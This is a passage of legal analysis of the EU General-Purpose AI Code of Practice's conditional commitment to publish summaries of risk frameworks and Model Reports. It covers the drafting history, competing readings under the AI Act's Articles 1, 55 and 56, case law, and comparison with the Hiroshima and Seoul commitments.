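| December 2024, Commitment 21 | "At a minimum, Signatories commit to publishing their Framework and their Model Reports" | Publish, with redactions |
| March 2025, Commitment II.16 | "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks" | Publish relevant information if necessary |
| July 2025, Measure 10.2 | "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks" | Publish summaries if necessary |

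The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* let a signatory publish "similar documents" in place of the Model Report, such as the model cards or system cards that many AI companies already release with new models. The signatory could redact safety information if releasing it would substantially increase systemic risk. It could redact commercial information only if disclosure would be harmful "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", a balancing test that is not in the final Code.

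The December draft also proposed performance indicators with deadlines. A company would publish its Framework within 15 working days of sending it to the AI Office, and its Model Report within five days of the model's release in the EU. The draft called for publication because the science of assessing systemic risks was young, and openness would help the public and outside researchers understand and mitigate those risks.

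According to the drafters' note, providers had said that publishing Model Reports was overly burdensome and went beyond the Act. The drafters responded by widening the grounds for redaction and accepting model cards as a substitute, but at that stage they kept the rule that signatories publish.

*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) introduced the condition in March 2025, asking signatories to publish "information relevant to the public understanding of systemic risks" where necessary. It left the details to a separate measure and removed performance indicators from the whole Code, which eliminated the proposed deadlines.

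The final text, from July, changed the condition again. The March wording concerned what would "enable" assessment and mitigation, which fits work by outsiders who need information from the company. The July text drops "enable" and the reference to public understanding, so a company can more easily argue that only its own assessment and mitigation count. But it also replaces "and" with "and/or", so a signatory can no longer say that publication must serve both assessment and mitigation.

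The drafters also softened the copyright chapter. The December draft had a measure headed "Publish a summary of the internal copyright policy", but the final Code only encourages signatories to do so. The drafters did, however, keep the publication of risk documents as a commitment.

Critics had objected to the Code's limits on transparency before July. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in the drafting, complained that the March draft required providers to disclose only "contact details". The complaint fits the general transparency section of the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which already only encouraged signatories to consider disclosing their documentation. But the draft's safety section still contained Commitment II.16.

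### The dispute of July 2025

The Commission presented the last round of changes to participants on 3 July 2025, a week before it published the Code. The next day, the European Writers' Council, SaferAI, The Future Society and several other organisations and academics sent it an open letter. According to the letter, the Commission said in the presentation that it was deleting the public transparency provisions because they had "no legal basis in the AI Act". The organisations and academics disputed this, citing the Act's purpose clause, Article 56, proportionality and the EU treaties, and asked the Commission to restore the wording of the second or third draft.

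Members of the European Parliament then took up the complaint. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers*, reported on 9 July that a cross-party group had sent the Commission written questions condemning the "last-minute removal of key areas", including public transparency. The group included Brando Benifei, Michael McNamara, Axel Voss, Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak (Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The group also objected that the Parliament had not been consulted on the changes, while most providers had reportedly received the full final draft.

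The Code published on 10 July nevertheless contains Measure 10.2. Either the drafters restored the publication commitment in the final week, or they had only narrowed it and the critics called that a removal. MLex's *Civil society, academics ask to enhance transparency in EU code* (2025) supports the second explanation, because its summary of a public statement, dated 7 July, describes the transparency measures as "limited" in the final text. The members of Parliament, who complained of being left out, may also have relied on descriptions of the changes.

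Two small oddities in the wording, however, suggest that publication may have been added late to a commitment that originally covered only record-keeping. The title of Commitment 10 is "Additional documentation and transparency" in the official PDF, but "Additional documentation" in Zacherl's unofficial edition. The commitment is also ungrammatical: signatories "commit to documenting" their work "and publish" summaries. This is weak evidence, because Zacherl asks readers to treat any difference from the official text as his own error, and a document that many people edit to a deadline can easily contain a grammatical slip.

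Whichever explanation is right, the claim that the Code lost its public transparency provisions is too strong. The final text no longer has the general rule, the deadlines or the balancing test for commercial secrets, but it still has a conditional commitment to publish summaries.

Industry bodies also criticised the final Code, but the reactions that Andrews quotes do not concern Measure 10.2 or the publication of risk documents. The Computer & Communications Industry Association Europe, a trade group for technology companies, called the Code overly prescriptive and said it went beyond the Act. Its specific complaints were about copyright and the lack of time to comply, and it acknowledged that the drafters had streamlined the safety measures. The Information Technology Industry Council asked for clear guidelines and enough time to implement the rules. The objection to publication, recorded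 in December 2024, came from providers that the drafters did not name.

The chairs and vice-chairs who led the work on the safety chapter wrote in a statement issued with the final Code that they had faced difficult trade-offs and "challenging legal constraints". They did not mention Measure 10.2. Benifei told Andrews's publication that model providers had "obtained important concessions" and so had no excuse not to uphold the Code. CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* reports that Benifei and McNamara, co-chairs of the Parliament's working group on the Act, urged everyone involved to resist efforts to dilute the Code. Their later support for the Code as a whole was not a retraction of their criticism of how the Commission had handled the changes.

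### Who decides what is necessary

The Code does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary. In practice the signatory decides first, because it writes the documents and controls its website. But the commitment applies where publication is "necessary", even if the signatory thinks otherwise, so the AI Office can disagree. It has the unredacted documents and can use them to form its own view.

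The AI Office can also ask why a company chose not to publish. Under Measure 10.1, signatories keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation so that they can show them to the AI Office on request. A decision not to publish would arguably be one of them. Signatories have also agreed that the chapter should be interpreted in line with any AI Office guidance on the Act, so the AI Office could issue criteria for when publication is necessary. But a signatory does not need permission to keep its documents private. Measure 10.2 does not require the AI Office to decide anything in advance, whereas the Code does specify this elsewhere. For example, the 15-day extension for Model Reports depends on the AI Office's view of the signatory's good faith.

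On a narrow reading of the condition, companies would rarely have to publish. The AI Office already receives the complete documents, and the company itself assesses the risks and installs the safeguards. Publication would be necessary only when someone else has to act, such as the maintainers of software in which the model has found a dangerous flaw.

The rules on release also support this reading. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may release a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable, and it must reduce unacceptable risks through safety and security measures. A company could argue that once a model has passed this test, there is nothing left for publication to mitigate. The drafting history supports the reading too, because the drafters replaced a publication requirement with a conditional one. In a Q&A last updated in July 2026, the European Commission also states that the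 Code neither creates new obligations nor extends existing ones. A broad publication commitment would be hard to reconcile with that position, because Article 55 does not mention publication.

But the argument from Measure 4.2 is too broad. If passing the release test always made publication unnecessary, Measure 10.2 would almost never apply to a model on the market. Signatories also keep assessing risks throughout a model's life, and their monitoring after release can include community-driven evaluations and support for research by academics and civil society. People doing this work may need to know what the company has already tested.

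On the broad reading, a public summary is a normal part of managing the risks of a new frontier model. Its supporters can cite the Glossary, which defines "systemic risk mitigations" to include "governance mitigations" and lists Commitments 1 and 7 to 10 under that term. Publication falls under Commitment 10, so the Code classes it as a mitigation, and a signatory cannot easily claim that publishing a summary is unrelated to reducing risk.

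The Glossary does not settle whether publication is necessary, though. It classes all of Commitment 10 as a mitigation, including the private records in Measure 10.1, and a mitigation may not be necessary in every case. For example, the Code lists restricting early access to vetted users as a safety mitigation but does not require it for every model. The argument from proportionality also depends on whether publication reduces risk in practice, which remains an open question.

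The exemptions are better evidence for the broad reading. The Code says that publication "is not necessary" for similarly safe or safer models. If publication were exceptional anyway, there would be little reason to exempt the models least likely to need it. The exemptions make more sense if a model that raises the level of risk would normally call for a summary. On the narrow reading, they may be there to give companies certainty in the easiest cases, but that does not explain why the Code also specifies what each published Model Report summary must include and extends the commitment to updates, which are rules for a regular practice.

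Elsewhere in the Code, "necessary" does not imply rarity either. The Glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, and signatories must take "appropriate" safety measures for every model the chapter covers. In March 2025, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* attached similar conditions to exploratory research and to sharing testing tools with other companies. The draft seems to use the phrase to link ordinary safety work to the Act's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk.

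Signatories have also accepted a rule of interpretation that favours the broad reading. Under recital (i) of the chapter, they recognise that its measures should be read in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and that purposive interpretation is "particularly important" because AI develops quickly. Using this recital to interpret a voluntary commitment raises fewer difficulties than using a law's purpose to add a duty that its articles do not contain, but the recital still cannot remove the condition. Under another recital, on proportionality, the level of detail in documentation and reporting should match the risk, which supports fuller summaries for the most dangerous models and shorter ones for the rest.

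The text as a whole best supports a moderate version of the broad reading. A signatory whose new model is materially riskier than its reference models should normally expect to publish a summary, and if it does not, it should be able to give reasons specific to that model. The text does not support automatic publication, which would leave the condition with no effect, or a policy of never publishing unless the AI Office objects.

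### One company with three models

Suppose a signatory releases a new frontier model in January 2027. In March it releases a smaller model that it trained to imitate the first. It also still sells an older model that reached the EU market in March 2025 and was trained with enough computing power to fall under the systemic-risk rules.

| | New frontier model | Smaller derived model | Older model |
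|---|---|---|---|
| Model Report for the AI Office | Due by release | Due by release, with a justification for any exemption | Not due under the Act's timetable before 2 August 2027 |
| Public summary | Yes, if and insofar as necessary | None, if similarly safe or safer | None for now; later, only if necessary and not exempt |
| What the company may cut | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | The same, if it loses the exemption | The same, if a summary becomes necessary |
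| Effect on the Framework | Its summary is no longer exempt | None while the frontier model is on sale | None while the frontier model is on sale |

The new model scores well above its predecessors on hacking tests, so it does not qualify as similarly safe. If it can also find and exploit flaws in widely used server software at a fraction of the earlier cost, publication would warn the people who run those servers and let outside researchers check whether the company's safeguards are strong enough. Both readings would then support publication, although a company that favours the narrow reading might publish only its findings on cyberattacks.

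The public summary would describe in general terms the test results and the company's safeguards, such as screening requests and limiting some functions to vetted users. The company could leave out the working attacks, the prompts that got past its filters and the layout of the systems that protect the model's weights. It could also leave out an unreleased training technique as commercially sensitive. It could not just state that it had assessed the risks and found them acceptable, because that would not describe the results or the safeguards.

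Measure 10.2 now also applies to the Framework. One of the company's models is not similarly safe or safer, so the company cannot use the Framework exemption and must consider whether a summary is necessary. That summary might explain the risk tiers and the safeguards planned for each, but the Code sets no minimum content for Framework summaries.

The smaller model scores below the frontier model on every relevant test and has the same safeguards. The company can use the frontier model as its reference, provided the frontier model has passed the full assessment and the AI Office has its Model Report. If the company had released both models on the same day and used the 15-day extension for the frontier model's report, it would have had trouble claiming the exemption immediately.

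With the exemption, the company publishes no summary for the smaller model. It still sends the AI Office a Model Report, or covers both models in a single report if it cannot explain its risk work on one without referring to the other. The company could lose the exemption if it made the smaller model's weights available for download, because users could then remove the model's safeguards. To keep the exemption, the company would have to show that this did not materially increase any of the systemic risks compared with the frontier model, which it offers only through its own servers.

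The Act's transition period covers the older model, so the company has no Model Report to summarise until 2 August 2027, unless it chooses to write one early. If it withdraws the model before that date, it will not need to publish a summary.

If the model stays on sale, the company can compare it with the frontier model. Lower test scores help but are not enough, because older models may have weaker safeguards. The company would have to show that any such difference does not materially increase the risk. If it cannot, Measure 10.2 applies in full and the company must decide whether a summary is necessary. A summary could be less necessary for a model that the public has used for more than two years than for a new one, since outside researchers may already have described the older model's weaknesses.

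These results can change after release. If a serious incident gave the company reasonable grounds to think the frontier model's risks were unacceptable, that model would no longer be a safe reference. The company would then have six months to find another reference for the smaller model or apply the whole chapter, including Measure 10.2, to the smaller model.

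## The argument from the Act's purpose clause

Article 55 does not mention publication, so an argument that the Act requires it must rest on another provision, such as the statement of purpose in Article 1(1). Under that provision, the Act's purpose is "to improve the functioning of the internal market" and "promote the uptake of ...", while "ensuring a high level of protection" of health, safety and fundamental rights against the harmful effects of AI systems and "supporting innovation".

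Transparency is not among these aims. Article 1(2), which lists the kinds of rules the Act contains, mentions transparency only for "certain AI systems", such as chatbots, whose users must be told they are talking to a machine. An argument for publishing risk documents therefore has to rest on the aim of "trustworthy" AI or the aim of a high level of protection.

### The argument step by step

In full, the argument runs as follows:

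1. Article 1(1) sets the aims of the whole regulation, so courts must read Article 55 in the light of them.
2. Article 55(1)(b) obliges providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but leaves open what that work includes.
3. A company has a commercial interest in finding its own model safe. The public can trust its findings, and rely on its safeguards, only if independent people can check them.
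4. The AI Office cannot do all of this checking, so researchers, journalists and other outsiders must be able to do some of it.
5. Outsiders can check only what they can read.
6. A court should prefer the reading of Article 55 that best achieves the Act's aims. The duty to assess and mitigate therefore includes publishing at least a summary of the work.

The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter also worried about the AI Office's capacity. In a July 2025 statement reproduced with the Code, they urged the Commission to expand the AI safety unit to 100 people. They wrote that the staff were exceptional but few, and that nobody was assigned to watch frontier developments. However, they proposed more staff, better pay and a foresight unit, which would strengthen the regulator without disclosing anything to the public.

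The word "trustworthy" gives the argument only limited support. Recital 27 of the Act links the word to ethics guidelines that a Commission-appointed expert group issued in 2019, and transparency is one of the seven principles in those guidelines. The recital explains transparency as traceability and explainability, telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, informing deployers about the system's capabilities and limits, and informing affected people about their rights. Publishing a developer's risk assessment would fit the spirit of that list, but the list does not mention it.

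Some scholars also doubt that disclosure makes AI safer. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) argues that the Act's mandatory disclosure is costly and unlikely to mitigate safety risks effectively, and that it could become a façade for developers who do not invest in safeguards. This criticism only partly applies to risk management documents, because it is aimed at the training-content summary, which was never mainly a safety document. Safety researchers would learn much more from a summary of dangerous-capability tests. The risk of a façade still applies, since a company can write a reassuring summary of a weak assessment.

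### Who makes the argument

Civil society groups have made this argument most directly. The open letter of 4 July 2025 cited the purpose clause when it disputed the Commission's reported view that public transparency had "no legal basis in the AI Act". A few months earlier, CAIDP had appealed to the same idea more loosely, warning that the March draft of the Code moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". Many other calls for openness are policy arguments. For instance, the Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* says the drafting process missed opportunities to use existing evidence on meaningful transparency. This criticism of the Code's quality could be right whether or not Article 55 contains a duty to publish.

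The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* comes close to making this argument. Its commitments on incident reports, whistleblowing, notifications and documentation each begin by naming the article of the Act that they help to fulfil. The commitment on public transparency, which comes straight after them, names no article and begins instead with the benefits of openness for the public and outside researchers. The drafters evidently saw a good purpose for publication, but they did not identify a provision that required it.

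Three months later, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* did link openness to the Act's aims. One of its drafting principles was to promote "further transparency between stakeholders", for which it cited Article 56 and recital 1, which sets out the same aims as Article 1(1). But stakeholders can be transparent with each other without publishing anything, for example by sharing test methods with other developers or information with researchers. The principle was also guidance for the drafters of a voluntary code.

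A group of providers rejected the idea that the Act's aims could extend its duties. *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, which is in the German parliament's lobby register and does not name the companies, argued that the Code should follow what the legislature had "enshrined within the text of the AI Act". It objected to preambles that would bring non-binding recitals into the providers' commitments. Its claim about publication was narrower. It said that "aspects" of the December commitment were outside the Act's legal scope, and asked the drafters to remove those that had no tangible safety benefit.

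### How far purposive interpretation can go

The Court of Justice has sometimes reached striking results by reading a law in light of its purpose. One example, *Saarland* (1988), also concerned information about a hazardous technology. The Euratom Treaty required member states to give the Commission data on plans for disposing of radioactive waste, so that it could issue an opinion. France sent the data for its Cattenom nuclear plant only after authorising the plant's discharges. The treaty did not expressly require the data to arrive before authorisation, but the Court held that they had to, because an opinion that came too late to influence the decision would be of little use.

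The Court was applying *effet utile*, the preference for a reading with practical effect. But the treaty already required the data to be supplied to the Commission, and the Court used the purpose to decide when it had to be supplied.

*Sturgeon* (2009) went further and is probably the best precedent for advocates of publication. The EU's air passenger regulation provided compensation for cancelled flights, but for delayed flights its articles provided only help such as meals and, in some cases, a refund. The Court held that passengers who arrive at least three hours late can claim compensation too. It relied on the regulation's aim of protecting passengers and on the principle of equal treatment, since passengers lose time in a long delay just as they do in a cancellation. Airlines asked the Court to reconsider, but it confirmed the result in *Nelson* (2012).

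So a judge who found a duty that Article 55 does not spell out would have some precedent. But the Court in *Sturgeon* relied heavily on equal treatment. The regulation already gave compensation to one group of passengers, and the Court extended it to another group in a comparable position. The AI Act does not require any model provider to publish its risk assessment, so there is no existing duty that a court could extend to other providers.

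*Effet utile* also gives only limited support to a duty to publish, because Article 55 works without publication. Even if a provider publishes nothing, Article 55 still makes it test its model and install safeguards, and the Commission can demand its documents, evaluate the model itself and impose a fine. The Act also provides for some outside checks, because a scientific panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office to systemic risks and companies that build on a model can lodge complaints. Publication might make the system work better, but *effet utile* allows courts only to keep a provision from becoming pointless, and gives them no general power to improve it.

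*Effet utile* does support a duty to warn in emergencies where a provider can reduce a danger only by warning the people exposed to it. Without the warning, the duty to mitigate would achieve nothing.

### Whether a statement of aims can create a duty

Opponents can reply that Article 1(1) states the regulation's purpose and does not itself require providers to do anything; the duties come later. The Court took a similar approach to the aims of the EEC Treaty in *Giménez Zaera* (1987). It had to decide whether a Spanish pensioner, who had lost his pension payments because he also had a public-sector job, could rely on the treaty's aim of raising the standard of living. The Court held that this aim was too general, and too dependent on other policies, to impose legal obligations on member states or give rights to individuals.

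The comparison is imperfect because that case was about a founding treaty, while Article 1(1) belongs to a detailed regulation. Article 1(1) is one of the Act's articles, not a recital, so opponents cannot rely directly on *Nilsson*, the 1998 judgment that denies binding force to preambles. But a description of aims does not oblige a company to act, even when it appears in an article. If it did, a provider could break the law by failing to promote the uptake of AI.

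Careful advocates can instead treat Article 55 as the source of the duty and use Article 1(1) to interpret it. *Giménez Zaera* does not rule out this argument, because it does not rely on the purpose clause to create a duty by itself. Its success depends on whether the wording of Article 55 can be read to require publication.

### The wording of Article 55

Courts do not let a law's purpose override clear wording. In *Bowden* (2001), three office workers at a British parcel company claimed paid holiday under the Working Time Directive, a law meant to protect workers' health and safety. The directive excluded road transport. Its purpose supported their claim, since office workers had no obvious need for special transport rules. But the EU Court of Justice held that the exclusion covered everyone in the sector. By then the legislature had adopted an amendment to narrow the exclusion.

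Article 55 is less clear than that. It does not exclude publication, and "mitigate" is a broad word. An advocate can fairly argue that telling outside researchers about a danger is one way to mitigate it. Unlike the office workers' claim, that reading would not contradict the text.

But even if publication is one way to mitigate a risk, it does not follow that Article 55 requires it. A provider might also filter requests, limit access or delay a release, and the article does not require any one of these in every case. The argument works only if "mitigate" lets a provider choose among its other safeguards but always requires it to publish. Nothing in Article 55 singles out publication in this way, and the argument from contrast makes such a requirement even harder to infer.

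The Digital Services Act has a purpose clause with aims very close to the AI Act's. Article 1(1) aims for a "safe, predictable and trusted online environment" that facilitates innovation and protects fundamental rights. The legislature still wrote a separate rule requiring large platforms to publish the results of their risk assessments. It would not have needed that rule if a purpose clause of this kind were enough to turn a duty to assess risks into a duty to publish the results.

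### Duties backed by fines

An unwritten duty is more troubling because the Commission can fine a provider that breaches Article 55. In *Könecke* (1984), a German agency wanted a company to pay the equivalent of a deposit that the agency had already released. The Court held that a penalty, even one outside criminal law, needs "a clear and unambiguous legal basis". This requirement rests on legal certainty, the principle that people and companies must be able to know what the law requires of them.

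Legal certainty does not prevent the law from changing, however. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case on cartel fines, the Court asked whether companies could reasonably have foreseen a change in how the Commission set the fines, and found that they could. In *Nelson*, airlines could not use legal certainty to escape the duty to compensate delayed passengers, although that case did not involve a fine.

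A frontier developer would have a strong case under the foreseeability test. It could point out that Article 55 has no publication clause and that the Code it signed makes publication conditional. It would also have had little reason to foresee a publication duty when its regulator, the Commission, reportedly took the view in July 2025 that public transparency lacked a legal basis.

This objection applies most strongly to punishment for past conduct. A court could in principle find that Article 55 requires publication, and the Commission could then give providers time to comply before fining anyone. But the duty would still carry fines later, which is a good reason to leave a new and general duty to the legislature.

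### Aims that pull in different directions

Even a court willing to rely on Article 1(1) would find several aims there, with no ranking among them. One aim, supporting innovation, may weigh against publication if a summary helps competitors or takes up the time of a company's safety staff. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a 2025 industry paper, tells providers to expect legal uncertainty that "could impact innovation" from duties that go beyond the Act. The paper makes this point about mandatory external testing and does not ask for any change to the publication commitment, which by then applied only where necessary.

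Supporters of disclosure deny that the aims conflict. *EU AI Act*, a set of comments on the March draft on the website of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, argues that a stronger commitment to public disclosure would support public safety, innovation and fair competition together. This is plausible for companies that build products on other firms' models and need to know which safeguards to add, but less obviously true for the developer whose methods would be disclosed. Both sides are predicting the effects of disclosure, and Article 1(1) gives a judge no way to choose between their predictions.

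The phrase "a high level of protection" does not establish a duty to publish either. In *Germany v Parliament and Council* (1997), a dispute over bank deposit guarantees, the Court held that consumer protection was not the Community's only objective and that the legislature did not have to adopt the highest level of protection found in any member state. In *Safety Hi-Tech* (1998), on substances that damage the ozone layer, it added that a high level of environmental protection need not be the highest that is technically possible. Even if publication would make people safer, that would not show that the Act requires it, because the legislature could regard testing, safeguards and supervision by the AI Office as a high level of protection already.

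Together, these replies show that the argument fails to establish a general duty to publish. The wording of Article 55 is the strongest objection. The conflict between the Act's aims is a weaker objection on its own, because courts often have to reconcile competing aims, but it leaves a judge without the clear direction needed to add a requirement that the article leaves out.

### Using purpose to read the Code

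The argument is stronger when used to interpret "necessary" in Measure 10.2. Signatories have agreed to purposive interpretation of the Code, so the objection that they had no warning is much weaker here.

The purpose that matters here differs slightly from the one in Article 1(1). The March draft of the Code listed the Act's aims in its preamble and added, "The Code shall be interpreted in this context." The final Code keeps those aims as its overarching objective but omits that sentence. The recital on interpretation in its safety chapter focuses on assessing and mitigating systemic risks.

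This change helps advocates of publication because it gives someone reading Measure 10.2 in light of the recital less reason to weigh innovation against safety, although the Code protects commercial secrets separately. But public trust is no longer a reason in its own right, which weakens the advocates' case. They must explain how a summary would help someone find or reduce a risk, and can't rely on the public's interest in knowing.

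Other parts of the safety chapter partly support that explanation. Its list of possible sources of systemic risk includes "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency", but this seems to refer to how well people can understand a model, not whether they can read its developer's report. Another recital says it is important to involve civil society and academia in understanding a model's effects, and mentions agreements to share information while protecting sensitive material. A company could therefore argue that it has involved outsiders by giving selected researchers confidential access. The advocate's best answer is that a company that chooses its own critics may leave out the people who would have spotted a mistake.

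The European Commission's October 2026 report on Commitment 8, which covers responsibility for risk inside companies, shows how reading the Code in light of its purpose can produce practical guidance. It combines legal analysis with best practices from other safety-critical industries to produce priorities and a checklist for providers. A similar study of Measure 10.2 could set out when a summary is normally necessary and what it should contain. That would make the commitment easier to apply, though it would still not bind companies that haven't signed the Code.

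### Permission to publish

Article 1(1) also supports the more modest claim that a publication measure belongs in a code written under the Act. The European Commission describes the Code as a tool to help ensure that models on the European market are "safe and transparent". A publication measure serves two of the Act's stated aims, trustworthy AI and the protection of safety, and binds only companies that accept it, so it would be odd to call it unrelated to the Act.

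The open letter's appeal to the purpose clause was most persuasive on this point. The Commission was right if it meant only that the Act does not compel publication. But Article 1(1) gives good reason to think the Code could include a commitment to publish, and the Code that appeared a week later included one. Companies can also go further than they have promised. According to the Open Data Institute, some organisations, including Hugging Face, published transparency reports in the EU's format soon after the Code came out.

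## The argument from Article 56 on codes of practice

Article 56 is the legal basis for the Code. Its opening paragraphs describe what a code of practice should contain and whose interests it should consider, so advocates of publication can cite more specific text than the purpose clause. The open letter of July 2025 also relied on Article 56. Advocates can make the modest claim that Article 56 permits a code to contain a publication measure, or the more ambitious claim that Article 56 requires publication.

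The current text of *Article 56* makes the ambitious conclusion hard to support. Its first five paragraphs impose duties only on the AI Office and the European AI Board, which represents the member states, and not on providers. These bodies must "encourage", "facilitate" or "aim to ensure" certain things. The Digital Omnibus did not change these paragraphs.

### What each paragraph offers

Under Article 56(1), codes should contribute to the "proper application" of the Act, "taking into account international approaches". If providers are more likely to assess risks properly when outsiders can check their work, a publication measure contributes to proper application. This is the same reasoning as under the purpose clause, but the argument is easier to make here because a measure in a code only has to contribute to proper application. The reference to international approaches is a further argument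 for publication, since two well-known international codes for frontier developers call for public reporting.

Under paragraph 2, codes should cover "at least" the duties in Articles 53 and 55, including four listed issues. The last is the measures and procedures for assessing and managing systemic risks, "including the documentation thereof", which must be proportionate to the risks. "Management" is arguably broader than "mitigate", the verb in Article 55. ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management, treats communication with outside stakeholders as part of the process, so an advocate could say that managing a risk includes telling people about it.

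The Code (Samwald et al.) defines systemic risk management more narrowly, as "coordinated processes and measures to direct an organisation with regard to systemic risk", which describes how a company runs itself.

The word "documentation" helps advocates even less, because a company can document its risk work without publishing any of it. Under the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, the AI Office can request a model's documentation on behalf of national authorities only when those authorities strictly need it for their supervisory tasks. The safety chapter also puts documentation and publication in separate measures. Measure 10.1, "Additional documentation", covers records for the AI Office, some of which signatories must keep for at least ten years, while Measure 10.2 is headed "Public transparency". The list in paragraph 2 does include one public document, the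 training summary, so the legislature was considering publication when it wrote only "documentation" for risk work.

Under paragraph 3, the AI Office may invite providers and national authorities to help draft a code, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process". The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports 427 submissions to the first consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. But helping to draft a code does not give participants access to the documents that companies later write under it.

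The better argument from paragraph 3 is about future revisions of the Code, which the AI Office must encourage as appropriate. Outside groups can't say much about whether the Code works if they have never seen a Framework or a Model Report. That is a sensible reason to publish something, though the AI Office could meet part of the need by publishing an overview of what it has received.

Advocates' best wording is in paragraph 4, under which drafters should consider what matters to "all interested parties, including affected persons". People whom a model could harm have an obvious interest in knowing how dangerous its developer thinks it is. However, providers are interested parties too, and so are the people who would suffer if a published detail helped an attacker. The AI Office has to weigh these interests, and paragraph 4 does not specify the outcome.

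Civil society groups have also used Article 56(4) for a different purpose. In its comments on the March 2025 draft, CAIDP cited it to argue that the Code could not make assessing risks to fundamental rights optional. CAIDP complained separately about weak transparency, citing established norms and the Act's emphasis on accountability.

Opponents of publication can point to paragraph 5, under which participants should report regularly "to the AI Office" on how they have implemented their commitments and with what results. They can infer that the legislature chose the regulator as the audience. The inference is fair but limited, because these are progress reports on the Code, not risk assessments, and naming one recipient does not exclude others. The safety chapter cites Article 56(5) as part of the legal basis for Commitment 1, under which signatories adopt a Framework and give the AI Office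 access to it, but not for the commitment to publish. The only document that Article 56 expressly requires anyone to publish is the Commission's own assessment of a code, under paragraph 6.

### The Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments

The G7 agreed the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* on 30 October 2023, about six weeks before negotiators settled the AI Act. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Act as inspired by the G7 code. Whoever wrote "international approaches" into Article 56 very probably had this code in mind.

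The code contains eleven actions for developers, two of which match the documents in dispute quite closely. Action 3 calls for "transparency reports containing meaningful information for all new significant releases", which should include details of safety and security evaluations and the results of red-teaming (adversarial testing). Action 5 calls on developers to disclose their risk management policies. The code has no general exception for secrets, although reporting under action 4, on sharing information with other organisations and the public, should safeguard intellectual property. The code is voluntary, and under it "different jurisdictions may take their own unique approaches" to implementation.

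The Seoul commitments came too late to influence the wording of Article 56. Governments announced them on 21 May 2024, the day the Council gave the AI Act its final approval. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The UK government had added more organisations by February 2025. Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, the company had to define thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below them.

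Under commitment VII, the companies also promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry all this out. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase the danger or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". It is unclear whether that balancing test applies to both exceptions or only to commercial information. Companies should still share the withheld information with trusted actors, such as their home governments.

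| | Hiroshima code | Seoul commitments | Measure 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General risk policy | Disclose it | Publish a safety framework | Publish a summary if necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks |
| Individual models | Publish a report for each significant new release | Report capabilities and limitations publicly | Publish a summary on the same condition |
| Commercial secrets | Protected when sharing information under action 4 | Protected if disclosure would do disproportionate harm | Protected, with no balancing test |
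| Models that add no risk | No exemption | No exemption | Exempt if similarly safe or safer |

Both texts were still in use in 2026. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a reporting scheme for the Hiroshima code and, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, publishes the reports it receives. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* counts 19 organisations in the first round. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* dates that round to 22 April 2025 and lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the participants. A second version followed on 28 May 2026, and the OECD (2026) reported that more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The reports describe an organisation's general practices, so they are closer to a Framework than to a Model Report.

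The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025. It also says that most risk management initiatives remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law.

So publishing a general account of risk management is normal among leading developers, and an advocate can fairly call it an international approach. But Article 56(1) only requires the AI Office to take such approaches "into account", which means the Office must consider them but is free to depart from them. Article 56(6) uses stronger wording, requiring the Commission to take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion when it assesses a code, and even then the decision belongs to the Commission.

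The Code's drafters did consider these approaches. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* cites Article 56(1) for them. Its examples are standards and metrics from AI safety institutes and standards bodies, which suggests the drafters were thinking at least partly of testing methods. They also knew the Seoul text well. The December 2024 draft included a balancing test for commercial information that used the same words as Seoul commitment VII, but the final Code dropped that test.

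The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, criticized the change of direction in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), objecting that the March wording "makes non-disclosure the default, and information-sharing the exception". The paper appeals to Article 56 and international approaches on a separate question, arguing that the Code should treat discrimination and privacy as systemic risks, as other international documents do.

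Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI all made the Seoul commitments and signed the Code's safety chapter, but they promised more on publication in Seoul. There they agreed to publish unless they had a reason not to, whereas Measure 10.2 calls for publication only when there is a reason for it. One explanation is that no regulator enforces the Seoul commitments, and companies tend to promise less when a promise can be enforced. A company that has published its framework since 2025 would have trouble claiming that a public summary is unworkable. Taking the framework down would break a political promise but would not by itself breach EU law.

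### Whether a code may go beyond the Act

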